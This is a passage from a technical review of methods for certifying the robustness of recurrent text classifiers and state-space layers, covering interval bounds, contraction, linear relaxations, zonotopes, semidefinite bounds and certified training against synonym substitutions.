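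This box does not shrink to a point when the perturbation vanishes. With the decay fixed at exactly 0.9 and the added term at 0.1, it still runs from 0 to 1, because the state passes through that range as the text repeats. With many state coordinates, the box also includes combinations that never occur, such as one coordinate's value after a single repetition paired with another's after a thousand.

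For ordinarily trained networks at ε = 10⁻⁸, the limit certificate held for 84% to 93.5% of reviews, while the certificate covering every number of repetitions held for at most 0.5%. The second certificate held far more often for networks trained with it in their objective.

A further variant puts one box around the embeddings of a given set of words, so it covers every context made up of those words, in any order and of any length. In the reported tests, it was informative mainly when the set contained a single word.

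Gated cells also always have a bounded steady-state box, since their hidden states cannot leave [−1, 1], but the box may be too wide to certify anything. A search found steady-state boxes for trained GRUs, but even with no perturbation, the median lower bound on the margin was about −15. For the word-level LSTMs, the search found no box for any review within its limit of 64 repetitions.

### Lipschitz constants from contraction

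Another way to cover all lengths is to prove that the cell contracts. Miller and Hardt call a recurrent network stable if there is a number λ below 1 such that, for any two states and any input,

‖cell(h, x) − cell(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖.

Let Lₓ be a Lipschitz constant of the cell with respect to its current input. If δₜ is the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed states, the triangle inequality gives

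δₜ ≤ λδₜ₋₁ + Lₓ‖change in xₜ‖.

Applying this repeatedly and summing the geometric series bounds the final state for each kind of perturbation:

| What changes | Largest change in the final state |
|---|---|
| The initial state, by δ, with T steps to follow | λᵀδ |
| One input, by ε, with j steps to follow | Lₓλʲε |
| Every input, each by up to ε | Lₓε/(1 − λ) |
| All inputs, with a total Euclidean budget of ε | Lₓε/√(1 − λ²) |

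The last two bounds do not depend on the sequence length. Multiplying them by the norm of the output weights gives a bound for the margin.

For the simple cell with tanh, λ can be the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix W if that norm is below 1. The running example, hₜ = tanh(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), has λ = 0.5 and Lₓ = 1, which gives a bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant at every length. If the inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and the state starts at zero, the state is never negative, so the pre-activation is at least 0.4 and the slope is at most 0.856. Using these state bounds multiplies both λ and Lₓ by 0.856 and lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant to 1.50. The exact constant peaks at 1.027 after two steps and then declines towards 0.92.

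The IBP boxes can become large even when the cell contracts, as the rotation example showed. They stay small if the absolute values in every row of W add up to less than 1, which is a stricter condition than contraction. If w is the largest such sum and u the largest for the input matrix, the boxes for a tanh cell never extend more than uε/(1 − w) from the unperturbed states. The rotation matrix has a spectral norm of 0.849 but absolute row sums of 1.2, so it contracts without meeting this condition.

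The same row sums give a curvature bound for every length. The second derivatives of a hidden unit obey the recursion derived earlier. With slopes of at most 1 and second derivatives of tanh of at most 0.770, their absolute values never add up to more than

0.770u²/(1 − w)³.

The curvature bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − w), so it rises steeply as w approaches 1 and the network's memory gets longer. With u = 1, raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the Lipschitz constant from 2 to 10 and the curvature bound from 6.2 to 770.

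Contraction also limits how much early inputs can affect the final state. Suppose no allowed input can take the network from a zero state to a state of norm greater than B in one step. The norm of the state then never exceeds B/(1 − λ), and restarting from zero k steps before the end changes the final state by at most λᵏB/(1 − λ). Miller and Hardt use a bound of this form to show that a feedforward network can imitate a stable recurrent one. For λ = 0.9 and B = 1, 88 steps bring the error below 0.001. A certificate for the last 88 steps, with that error subtracted from the margin, therefore covers any longer sequence.

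A network may contract even if the distance between its trajectories, measured in a given norm, does not shrink at every step. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) uses a weaker definition, in which the distance between two trajectories after t steps is at most Kαᵗ times the initial distance, with α below 1. K may exceed 1, so trajectories can move apart before they converge. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) can double the length of a vector in the first step but halves it at every later step. One can use semidefinite programming to search for a weighted distance that shrinks from the first step. The Lipschitz constant when every input moves by up to ε is then KLₓ/(1 − α).

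### Stability conditions for LSTMs

An LSTM's forget gate is always below 1, so the old cell state fades. The difficulty is the feedback from the hidden state through the gates and the candidate. Miller and Hardt limit this feedback separately for each recurrent matrix. Let F be the largest value that any forget gate can take. Their conditions apply to the largest absolute row sum:

| Recurrent matrix | Limit on row sums | Limit if F = 0.9 |
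|---|---|---|
| Input gate and output gate | below 1 − F | 0.1 |
| Candidate | at most (1 − F)/4 | 0.025 |
| Forget gate | below (1 − F)² | 0.01 |

If all the conditions hold, the network contracts in Euclidean distance over a block of steps whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of units. Miller and Hardt describe the conditions as fairly restrictive. Imposing them during training reduced performance only slightly on music and on labelling the words of travel queries. On word-level language modelling, it raised perplexity from 95.7 to 113.2 (lower is better).

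Control engineers have developed less restrictive conditions for a property called incremental input-to-state stability. It requires that the effect of the initial state dies out and that a small difference between two input sequences causes only a small difference between the states. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, track the distances between two cell states and between two hidden states. One step multiplies this pair by at most the matrix A with rows

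(F, α) and (OF, Oα + ¼ tanh(C)‖Uₒ‖)

where α = ¼C‖U_f‖ + I‖U_g‖ + ¼G‖Uᵢ‖.

I and O are the largest values of the input and output gates, G is the largest absolute value of the candidate, and C = IG/(1 − F) bounds the cell state. The U matrices are the recurrent weights, measured by their spectral norms, and each ¼ is the maximum slope of the logistic function. The entries of A come from the same product rule as the LSTM Jacobian, with every factor at its largest magnitude. The network is incrementally stable if the spectral radius of A is below 1.

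Suppose F = 0.8, I = O = 0.6, G = 0.5 and every recurrent matrix has norm 0.2. Then C = 1.5, α = 0.22 and the spectral radius is 0.94, so the condition holds. If the norms are 0.3 instead and the gate limits stay the same, the spectral radius rises to 1.01 and the condition fails.

The largest gate values depend on how large the hidden state can be, so Yoshihara and colleagues refine the bounds in rounds. They first assume only that the hidden state lies in [−1, 1] and compute F, I, O, G and C. These imply a smaller range for the hidden state, here ±0.6 × tanh(1.5) = ±0.54, from which they compute smaller limits, and they repeat the process. This amounts to IBP on a single cell with one symmetric interval for all units. The spectral radius never rises from one round to the next. Without the refinement, the condition is the same as in earlier work, including *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*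 (Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues, 2023), which proved that a stack of LSTM layers is incrementally stable if every layer meets the condition.

The spectral radius also limits how long the network takes to recover from a burst of faulty inputs. At a spectral radius of 0.94, a deviation shrinks a thousandfold in roughly 110 steps, apart from a constant factor that Yoshihara and colleagues also compute.

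*Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar-looking condition that guarantees much less. It requires only that F + I‖U_g‖ is below 1, where the norm is now the largest absolute row sum. This guarantees ordinary input-to-state stability, meaning that bounded inputs lead to bounded states. It gives no Lipschitz constant by itself, because it does not compare two trajectories. Manchester and colleagues point out that a recurrent network with bounded activations always has bounded states, but nearby trajectories can still diverge chaotically within those bounds.

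All these conditions use worst-case norms, so they are conservative, and a network that fails them may still contract. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) notes that the corresponding conditions for GRUs are conservative for the same reason.

Norm conditions can still prove contraction when the IBP box becomes wide. In the contracting LSTM described above, the gates are constant, so their exact values can replace the limits in A. The spectral norm of the candidate's recurrent matrix is 0.849, and the spectral radius of A is 0.848. This proves contraction, even though the IBP box grows towards a width of at least 0.94 for every positive ε. Contraction keeps every perturbed state within about 4.7ε of the unperturbed one, and a program can intersect the IBP box with that range at every step. For small ε, the slope intervals then stay narrow however long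 the sequence is.

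## Tighter methods and their cost

Plain intervals give loose bounds when they discard information about how quantities depend on one another. Linear relaxation, zonotopes, disks and splitting each recover some of that information but require more computation. These four methods bound states and outputs, while semidefinite programming bounds the Lipschitz constant. To bound derivatives over a region, one can use the tighter state bounds in the interval derivative pass or apply linear relaxation directly to the derivatives.

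### Linear bounds on an unrolled cell

Linear relaxation replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one below it and one above it over the whole pre-activation interval [l, u]. For a ReLU whose interval contains zero, Lin and Hong use two parallel lines:

uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If the interval does not contain zero, the ReLU is already linear. For tanh on an interval of positive numbers, the chord between the endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it.

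Let the margin after two steps be m = v · h₂ + β, and write zₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b for the pre-activations. A backward pass finds a lower bound on m:

1. Start with c₂ = v, the coefficients on h₂.
2. For each unit, take the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. Multiplying each coefficient by the slope of its line gives g₂, so m ≥ g₂ · z₂ plus a constant.
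3. Substitute z₂ = W h₁ + U x₂ + b. The coefficients on h₁ are now c₁ = g₂W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for h₁. With k for the sum of all the constants, the result is m ≥ g₁W h₀ + g₁U x₁ + g₂U x₂ + k.
5. If each input may move by up to ε, evaluate the right-hand side at the unperturbed inputs and subtract ε(‖g₁U‖_q + ‖g₂U‖_q), where q is the dual norm.

Longer sequences require repeating steps 2 and 3 once per time step. Lin and Hong run the pass for each class score. Starting the pass from the difference between two classes' rows of output weights instead bounds the margin between those classes directly.

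Take a ReLU cell with three hidden units:

p′ = ReLU(x + 1), q′ = ReLU(p), r′ = ReLU(p + x − 1)

The state starts at zero, both inputs lie in [−1, 1] and the margin after two steps is q₂ − r₂ + 0.5. IBP bounds q₂ and r₂ within [0, 2], so its lower bound on the margin is −1.5. For linear relaxation, the pre-activation of r₂ lies in [−2, 2], which gives r₂ ≤ ½(p₁ + x₂ − 1) + 1. Since q₂ = p₁ and p₁ = x₁ + 1, the margin is at least ½x₁ − ½x₂ + ½, whose minimum is −0.5. The true minimum margin is 0.5, so linear relaxation halves IBP's error, but it does not certify the prediction because its lower bound is still negative.

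Linear bounds can also be looser than interval bounds. In the running example with one hidden unit, IBP gives the exact upper bound on h₂, 0.701, while linear relaxation with tangents at the midpoints gives 0.709. A program can compute both upper bounds and keep the smaller.

The lines depend on the pre-activation intervals, so the program has to find those first. CROWN runs a separate backward pass for every unit at every step. A pass from step t goes back through t steps, so the total work grows with the square of the sequence length. CROWN-IBP takes the intervals from IBP and runs only the final backward pass. Its work grows linearly with the sequence length, but its lines are loose when the IBP intervals are wide.

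### Products of gates

An LSTM multiplies gates by other uncertain quantities, so bounding it requires planes for functions of two variables, such as σ(o)tanh(s). Ko and colleagues identify this coupling as a main obstacle to verifying recurrent networks. Their program POPQORN handles simple cells, LSTMs and GRUs, and they describe it as the first to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks. It encloses each product between two planes and then runs the backward pass. It finds the planes by gradient-based optimisation, which is slow because every product needs its own planes.

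In Cert-RNN, Du and colleagues replaced this search with formulas. Their zonotopes describe each coordinate as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. Coordinates can share error terms, and linear maps preserve these relations exactly. For tanh, Cert-RNN bounds the curve with two lines parallel to the chord and adds one new error term to cover the gap between them.

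For a gate a and another factor b, with centres a_c and b_c and radii a_r and b_r, the simpler of their two product rules is

ab = b_c a + a_c b − a_c b_c ± a_r b_r.

It is sound because the term it leaves out, (a − a_c)(b − b_c), is at most a_r b_r in absolute value. The finer rule bounds σ(o)tanh(s) in one operation, so the logistic function, tanh and the product do not each add an error.

In the earlier example of two opposed gates, i = σ(p) and f = σ(−p) with p in [−1, 1], i + f is always 1, but IBP returned [0.54, 1.46]. Bounding each gate between two parallel lines gives i as 0.5 + 0.231p and f as 0.5 − 0.231p, each to within 0.0071. The terms in p cancel in the sum, which leaves [0.986, 1.014].

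Du and colleagues compared the two programs by perturbing one time step at a time and taking the smallest certified radius over the steps. The table gives averages for networks with 32 hidden units.

| Network | Radius, POPQORN | Radius, Cert-RNN | Minutes, POPQORN | Minutes, Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, digits, 2 steps | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Simple, digits, 14 steps | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
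| LSTM, digits, 1 step | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 47 | 2.7 |
| LSTM, digits, 7 steps | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,523 | 91 |
| Simple, film reviews | 0.0091 | 0.0207 | 1,342 | 40 |
| LSTM, film reviews | no result | 0.0080 | no result | 2,464 |

On the digit LSTMs, Cert-RNN was about 17 times faster, but its advantage in radius fell from 23% at one step to 4% at seven. On the simple digit networks, Cert-RNN increased the radii more but was slower.

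Prover, the program presented in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, finds its planes by sampling. To bound a product from below, it takes three steps:

1. Sample points from the rectangle of possible values and compute the product at each.
2. Use linear programming to find the plane that stays below all the samples with the smallest total gap.
3. Find the largest amount by which the plane exceeds the product anywhere in the rectangle, and lower the plane by that amount.

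The last step makes the plane sound, because the samples alone do not cover the whole rectangle. For σ(o)tanh(s), with o in [0.4, 1.6] and s in [0.22, 0.77], one such plane is 0.04o + 0.46s + 0.01. (The paper prints a different range for s, on which this plane would not be a lower bound.)

The planes with the smallest gap do not always give the best certificate. In the paper's worked example, they give a lower bound of −0.11 on a margin that is always positive. Prover therefore keeps several planes for each product and uses gradient descent to find the weighted average that most improves the bound on the margin. A weighted average of sound planes is itself sound, so the bound is still valid even if a poor search makes it looser.

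Prover certified speech classifiers on raw audio, which also required bounding the squares and logarithms in the audio preprocessing. The Prover paper reports that POPQORN did not scale to this task.

### Splitting units at zero

When linear bounds fail to certify a prediction, Lin and Hong use branch and bound on a hidden unit whose pre-activation interval [l, u] contains zero. They split the interval into [l, 0] and [0, u], and the prediction is certified if both cases succeed.

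Splitting r₂ is enough in the three-unit example. If r₂ is on, the margin is 1.5 − x₂, and if it is off, the margin is 1.5 + x₁. Both are at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum.

Splitting a tanh unit's input range tightens its bounds but does not make them exact, because the function is still curved on each piece. Zero is not always the best split point. For LSTM gates, Lin and Hong choose the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines.

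Each split can double the number of cases. Lin and Hong therefore rank the hidden units by SHAP scores, which are gradient-based estimates of how much each unit contributes to the score of the correct class. They keep the top five and split those at the earliest time steps first, because a tighter bound at an early step also tightens the later ones. Their limit of 31 splits is enough to cover every combination of the five. The number of cases does not depend on the number of input coordinates, as it does when the input region is bisected.

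They tested 50 inputs per network. For each input, they raised the Euclidean perturbation allowed at every step in increments of 0.001 until linear bounds failed, then tried splitting at that size. The table shows how many inputs splitting certified after linear bounds had failed.

| Task | Steps | Hidden units | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images as sequences | 8 | 16 | 24 of 43 | 35 of 50 |
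| CIFAR-10 images as sequences | 8 | 64 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 images as sequences | 32 | 16 | 18 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 images as sequences | 32 | 64 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes of digits | 30 | 16 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Pen strokes of digits | 30 | 64 | 10 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Pen strokes of digits | 45 | 16 | 5 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Pen strokes of digits | 45 | 64 | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

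Splitting generally succeeded less often on longer sequences, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. For LSTMs with eight hidden units on handwritten digits, splitting certified 38 of 49 inputs at two steps and 15 of 50 at seven. These counts give little information about the size of the gain, because an input may have gained only 0.001 in certified radius.

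Splitting took longer than linear bounds alone at every sequence length. The overhead was larger for tanh, whose lines the program has to recompute in each case. Ranking the units took longer on longer sequences, but most of the computation went into bounding the separate cases.

### Boxes, zonotopes, disks and CROWN compared

Xie and Alanwar also compared several methods on the same film-review networks in their test of one perturbed word at varying distances from the end. Zonotopes gain new error terms at every nonlinear operation, so the program keeps a fixed number and encloses the rest in a box. The table gives median radii for one GRU and one LSTM.

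| Method | GRU, distance 1 | GRU, distance 16 | GRU, distance 64 | LSTM, distance 1 | LSTM, distance 16 | LSTM, distance 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.026 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0.034 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.024 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0.047 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Zonotope, 2,048 terms | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.078 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| CROWN | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

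From distance 64 on, boxes and CROWN-IBP certified nothing for any review. CROWN-IBP's final backward pass does not help once the boxes that determine its lines have reached their full width. CROWN's radius at distance 64 was at least a tenth of its radius at distance 1 for every review, and about half at the median. At distance 64, one CROWN bound took 160 seconds for the GRU and 181 for the LSTM, compared with about 0.2 seconds for boxes. At distance 128, one GRU bound took 8.4 minutes.

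Zonotopes worked at much longer distances. The next table gives the longest tested distance at which, for at least half of the reviews, the radius was still at least a tenth of its value at distance 1. The times are for computing one bound at distance 1,024, the longest tested.

| Error terms kept | GRU, distance reached | GRU, time | LSTM, distance reached | LSTM, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 5 s | 16 | 6 s |
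| 2,048 | 128 | 10 s | 512 | 11 s |
| 4,096 | 512 | 18 s | 1,024 | 20 s |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 41 s | 1,024 | 37 s |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 48 s | 1,024 | 71 s |

CROWN certified a larger radius at short distances, 1.4 to 2.9 times that of the largest zonotope at distance 64. But a zonotope could cover 1,024 words in less time than CROWN needed for 64. It is an open question whether any fixed number of error terms is enough for every length.

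Real diagonal state-space layers gain less from tighter methods as the distance grows, because their recurrence does not make boxes looser. On Mamba, a zonotope with 256 terms certified a radius 110 times that of boxes at distance 1 and 30 times at distance 512. On the S4D-type network, the ratio fell from 10 to 1.1 over the same distances. At distance 512, the zonotope's radius on the S4D-type network was more than 1% smaller than that of boxes for 48% to 72% of reviews, depending on the trained network. Xie and Alanwar suggest that this happens because linear bounds on the curved operations loosen at the larger perturbations possible at that distance.

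CROWN certified a radius 44 times that of boxes at distance 1 on the minGRU-type network and 20 times on the S4D-type one. On Mamba, its bounds became infinite or undefined in almost every search. CROWN-IBP certified only 58% to 84% of the radius of plain boxes across the three networks. A likely reason is that the software bounds SiLU as a product of two independent factors, while Xie and Alanwar's boxes use its exact range.

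Disks work well for **complex diagonal layers**. For a state hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + bxₜ, where xₜ may move by up to r, the disk's radius ρ changes to |λ|ρ + |b|r at each step, regardless of the rotation angle. With λ and b fixed, the radius is at most π/2 times the greatest distance from the disk's centre to a reachable state, however long the sequence. At distance 128, boxes and CROWN-IBP certified nothing. On one of the two networks tested, disks certified a median radius of 0.0034 in 0.1 seconds, and CROWN certified 0.075 in 67 seconds.

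Plain boxes certified more reviews than CROWN on networks trained with IBP when every word could be replaced with a near-synonym. On 30 reviews of at most 64 words, boxes certified 57% for the minGRU-type network and 60% for the S4D-type one, while CROWN certified 43% and 37% and took 155 and 49 seconds per bound. No method certified any reviews for the ordinarily trained networks.

### Semidefinite bounds on the Lipschitz constant

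Hamelbeck and Schiffer extend LipSDP, the semidefinite method for feedforward networks, to an unrolled network of simple cells. If a unit's slope always lies between α and β, and its pre-activation and output differ by Δz and Δh between two runs, then

(Δh − αΔz)(Δh − βΔz) ≤ 0.

As in LipSDP, a weighted sum of these inequalities proves a bound on the change in output, here

‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ(‖Δh₀‖² + ‖Δx₁‖² + … + ‖Δx_T‖²),

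where y is the output at the last step and √ρ is the Lipschitz constant. With slopes between 0 and 1, this constant holds for all inputs and initial states.

For the two-step running example with a fixed initial state, the method returns √1.25 ≈ 1.118. No method that uses only the fact that the slopes lie between 0 and 1 could give a smaller bound, since both slopes could equal 1. The interval Jacobian gives a smaller Euclidean constant, 0.782, when both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6], because it uses the slopes that occur for those inputs.

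On the 100 water-tank networks, the certified constant exceeded the largest sensitivity found by gradient search by less than 1% for one-step sequences and by about 30% for long ones. These figures may overstate how loose the certified constant is, because the search gives only a lower bound on the true constant. Random sampling with ten million input pairs gave even lower estimates, and the shortfall grew with sequence length.

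Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried limiting the inputs to [−1, 1]. They used IBP to find a slope range for each unit, starting from hidden states anywhere in [−1, 1]. This lowered the constant by only 1.1% on average, which they considered too little to justify giving up a global guarantee. Such a wide input range still allows pre-activations near zero, where tanh is steepest. A small box around one input could narrow the slope ranges much more, but they did not test this.

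The matrix in the semidefinite programme has one row for every input coordinate and every hidden unit at every step. With 64 units, three inputs per step and 100 steps, it has 6,764 rows.

### Tighter bounds on derivatives

Any method that narrows the pre-activation intervals also narrows the slope ranges in the derivative pass. In an earlier example, two units computed tanh(x₁), with x₁ in [0, 1], and the next step took their difference. IBP bounds the difference to [−0.762, 0.762], so the slope of a tanh applied to it lies between 0.587 and 1. A zonotope bounds the difference to [−0.082, 0.082], which raises the lower bound on the slope to 0.993.

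Linear relaxation can also bound the derivatives themselves, as Shi and colleagues did for feedforward networks. The same calculation works on an unrolled recurrent cell. Take the running example with recurrent weight −0.5, and let s₁ and s₂ be the tanh slopes at the two steps. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of s₂(1 + 0.5s₁). Intervals give 0.983 × 1.428 = 1.403, although the two slopes never peak together. Linear bounds keep track of how both depend on x₁:

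1. A tangent to the slope function gives s₁ ≤ 0.786 − 0.727(x₁ − 0.5).
2. A tangent for s₂, combined with the upper line for h₁, gives s₂ ≤ 0.980 + 0.193(x₁ − 0.5) − 0.492(x₂ − 0.4).
3. If a is at most A and b is at least B, then ab ≤ Ab + Ba − AB. Applying this to s₂ ≤ 0.983 and 1 + 0.5s₁ ≥ 1.356 gives an upper bound of 1.366 − 0.095(x₁ − 0.5) − 0.667(x₂ − 0.4).

This last expression has a maximum of 1.375, at (0.4, 0.4). The true constant is 1.367, and two rounds of bisection, with 16 boxes, gave 1.378. For an LSTM, most terms of the derivative multiply several uncertain factors, and each product needs its own bounding plane.

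### Choosing a method

The times below come from the two-layer networks with 64 units that Xie and Alanwar tested. They are only a rough guide for other networks.

| Cell and activation | Sequence length | Quantity bounded | Method to try | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell, increasing activation, no negative weights | Any | Hidden state | IBP, which is already exact | About two ordinary passes |
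| Simple cell, ReLU | Tens of steps | Output | Linear bounds, then splitting | Up to twice as many cases per split |
| Simple cell, tanh | Tens of steps | Output | Linear bounds, intersected with IBP | Grows with the square of the length |
| LSTM or GRU | Up to about 64 steps | Output | CROWN | Up to 3 minutes per bound |
| LSTM or GRU | Hundreds of steps | Output | Zonotope with thousands of error terms | 10 to 70 seconds per bound |
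| Real diagonal state-space layer | Any | Output | IBP with exact ranges, then a small zonotope | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for IBP |
| Complex diagonal layer, fixed coefficients | Any | Output | Disks | 0.1 seconds |
| Simple cell, tanh or ReLU | Short to medium | Global Lipschitz constant | Semidefinite programming | Rises steeply with units × steps |
| Any cell with tanh or logistic activations | At most about ten input numbers in total | Local Lipschitz constant | Interval Jacobian with bisection | Up to 1,024 times as many boxes per round |
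| Any cell with tanh or logistic activations | Longer | Local Lipschitz constant or curvature | Interval derivatives using tighter state bounds | The state method plus the derivative passes |

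## Training a network that can be certified

Xie and Alanwar could not certify any prediction of their ordinarily trained networks when every word of a film review could change to a near-synonym, partly because the bounds were loose. At a looseness of 500, near the low end of their measurements, a perturbation that lowers the true margin by 0.01 lowers the interval bound by 5.

The networks are also vulnerable to synonym substitutions. A search for harmful synonyms cut Mamba's accuracy from 87.9% to 50.3%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 0%, the certified share, and about 50%. No sound method can certify a prediction that an allowed synonym changes. A similar search on 200 reviews left the LSTM with 61.5% accuracy and the GRU with 58.5%.

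Training can improve both the bounds and the network. After training with interval bounds, the looseness ratio of networks with real diagonal layers fell to between 1.65 and 2.01. A ratio this low means few paths through the network still cancel.

### The IBP loss and its schedule

Ordinary training of a classifier minimises the cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the margin grows. For two classes and a margin m, it is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). IBP training applies the same loss to the worst scores that the bounds allow:

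1. Run the interval pass on a box around the training example.
2. Take the lower bound for the correct class's score and the upper bound for every other score.
3. Compute the cross-entropy from these scores.
4. Add the ordinary loss with some weight, and backpropagate through the interval operations to update the network.

In the two-step example, the unperturbed margin of 0.124 gives a loss of 0.63. The lower bound on the margin, 0.030, gives a loss of 0.68. Bounding the two scores separately, as in step 2, gives a worst margin of −0.14 and a loss of 0.77. Since the bounds are sound, the loss computed from them is never smaller than the loss under the worst allowed perturbation.

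Early in training, full-size boxes can produce bounds so wide that the easiest way to lower the loss is to make the output independent of the input. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with the ordinary loss and boxes of size zero, then gradually increase the perturbation size and the weight of the worst-case loss.

Three of Xie and Alanwar's GRUs, trained with a robust loss for repeating text, show how training can fail. Two gave every review the same label, so all their correct predictions had certificates, but their clean accuracies (accuracies on unperturbed text) were 52.6% and 47.4%, the shares of the two labels in the test set. The third kept a clean accuracy of 89.4% but had no certificates.

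### Word and character substitutions

Two groups extended IBP training to text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained text classifiers, including LSTMs, against every combination of allowed synonyms. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, covered substitutions of characters as well as words.

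Bouri and Saoud list results for Jia and colleagues' method on film reviews. A bidirectional LSTM trained with it had a clean accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training. Under three attacks, its accuracy was between 67.5% and 67.8%, while the ordinary network's was below 2%. A convolutional network trained with the method was more accurate than the LSTM, at 81.7% on clean text and about 76% under attack.

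The schedule can greatly affect clean accuracy. In Xie and Alanwar's first study, their IBP-trained networks reached only 62% to 68%. The minGRU-type network reached about 84% with a linear schedule adapted from Jia and colleagues.

### Penalising derivative bounds

Bouri and Saoud avoid running intervals through the whole sequence. Their loss is

(1 − β) × cross-entropy + β × the sum of all entries of M

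where M is the growth bound matrix of the last LSTM cell in each direction and β sets the strength of the penalty. All steps share the same weights, so the penalty may lower the sensitivity at earlier steps too, though it does not bound it.

The table gives their results for bidirectional LSTMs on film reviews. The greedy attack replaces one word at a time, while the genetic and particle swarm attacks search over combinations of replacements. ASCC trains on adversarial examples from the region spanned by each word and its synonyms.

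| Training | Clean accuracy | Greedy attack | Genetic attack | Particle swarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% |
| Growth bound penalty | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

The last three columns show accuracy under attack, which can overstate the true robust accuracy, although the paper calls the 84.3% figure certified. The penalised network's accuracy under attack varies by 7.5 points depending on the attack.

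The penalty reduced the total sensitivity, the sum of the entries of M, from 96.50 to 45.33. But a lower sum does not guarantee high accuracy under attack. For S4, the sum fell by 43%, but the penalised network had only 43% to 53% accuracy under attack.

Training with the penalty took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds for IBP. An interval pass needs only about twice the multiplications of an ordinary one, so much of this gap may come from the software. Ordinary LSTM steps usually run in heavily optimised library code, which interval steps cannot use directly.

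Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a second penalty, the sum of upper bounds on the absolute second derivatives of the last cell. With 64 hidden units and 300-number word vectors, each direction has about 11.7 million such bounds. Their certificate limits the change in output i by

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where T contains the second-derivative bounds. But M already bounds the slopes throughout the region, so the first sum is a valid bound on its own and the second only loosens it. Curvature tightens a certificate if the first sum uses the exact gradient at the centre, as in the earlier two-step example.

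Bouri and colleagues report accuracies under attack of 85.6% to 92.4% on film reviews, higher than those from the 2025 penalty. However, they count only reviews that the network classified correctly before the attack. Multiplying by the clean accuracy of 88.4% gives roughly 76% to 82% of all reviews. The 2025 results appear to count every sampled review, so the second penalty shows no clear gain on this task. It also lowered clean accuracy from 73.0% to 66.4% on a ten-topic classification task.

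### The finite-horizon blind spot

Training usually computes a robust loss on sequences no longer than the training texts. Xie and Alanwar found that slowing a state coordinate, or channel, can lower this loss without reducing the uncertainty the channel eventually accumulates. They call this a blind spot of finite-horizon training.

Consider a channel that starts from zero and follows

hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) gₜ

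where each gₜ may vary by up to 1 in either direction. The minGRU-type layer has this form, except that its decay a changes with the input. At each step, the channel multiplies its old radius by a and adds 1 − a. After K steps the radius is 1 − aᴷ, which approaches 1 for every a between 0 and 1.

| Decay a | Time constant, 1/(1 − a) | Radius after 512 steps | Radius after 10,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
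| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.401 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.050 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 steps | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 1 |

With 512-word training texts, raising a from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the radius in the loss about 20 times smaller but leaves the limit at 1. The channel's unperturbed value shrinks in the same way, so within a training text the robust loss is almost the same as if the channel did not exist.

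Mamba has the same weakness because its added term is also roughly proportional to 1 − a in slow channels. The S4D-type layer that Xie and Alanwar tested has no such factor, so the same change in a would raise the radius after 512 steps from 99 to 499, and slowing the channel would increase the loss. Some other recurrent layers scale the input by about √(1 − a), which makes the problem worse because the same change lowers the radius after 512 steps from 9.9 to 5.0 but raises the limit from 10 to 100.

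IBP training had a large effect on certificates in their first study. The table gives the average share of reviews certified after this training, first for the review alone and then in the limit where neutral text is repeated infinitely many times before it.

| Network | Review alone | Infinite repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6% | 3.8% |
| minGRU-type | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| S4D-type | 42.5% | 39.8% |

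IBP training created very slow channels. On unperturbed text, none of the ordinarily trained networks had a channel with a time constant above 4,096 steps. After IBP training, the share of channels above that limit was 28% to 61% in the minGRU-type networks and 0.1% to 30% in Mamba. The S4D-type networks had none, excluding one run that had nearly collapsed to a single label.

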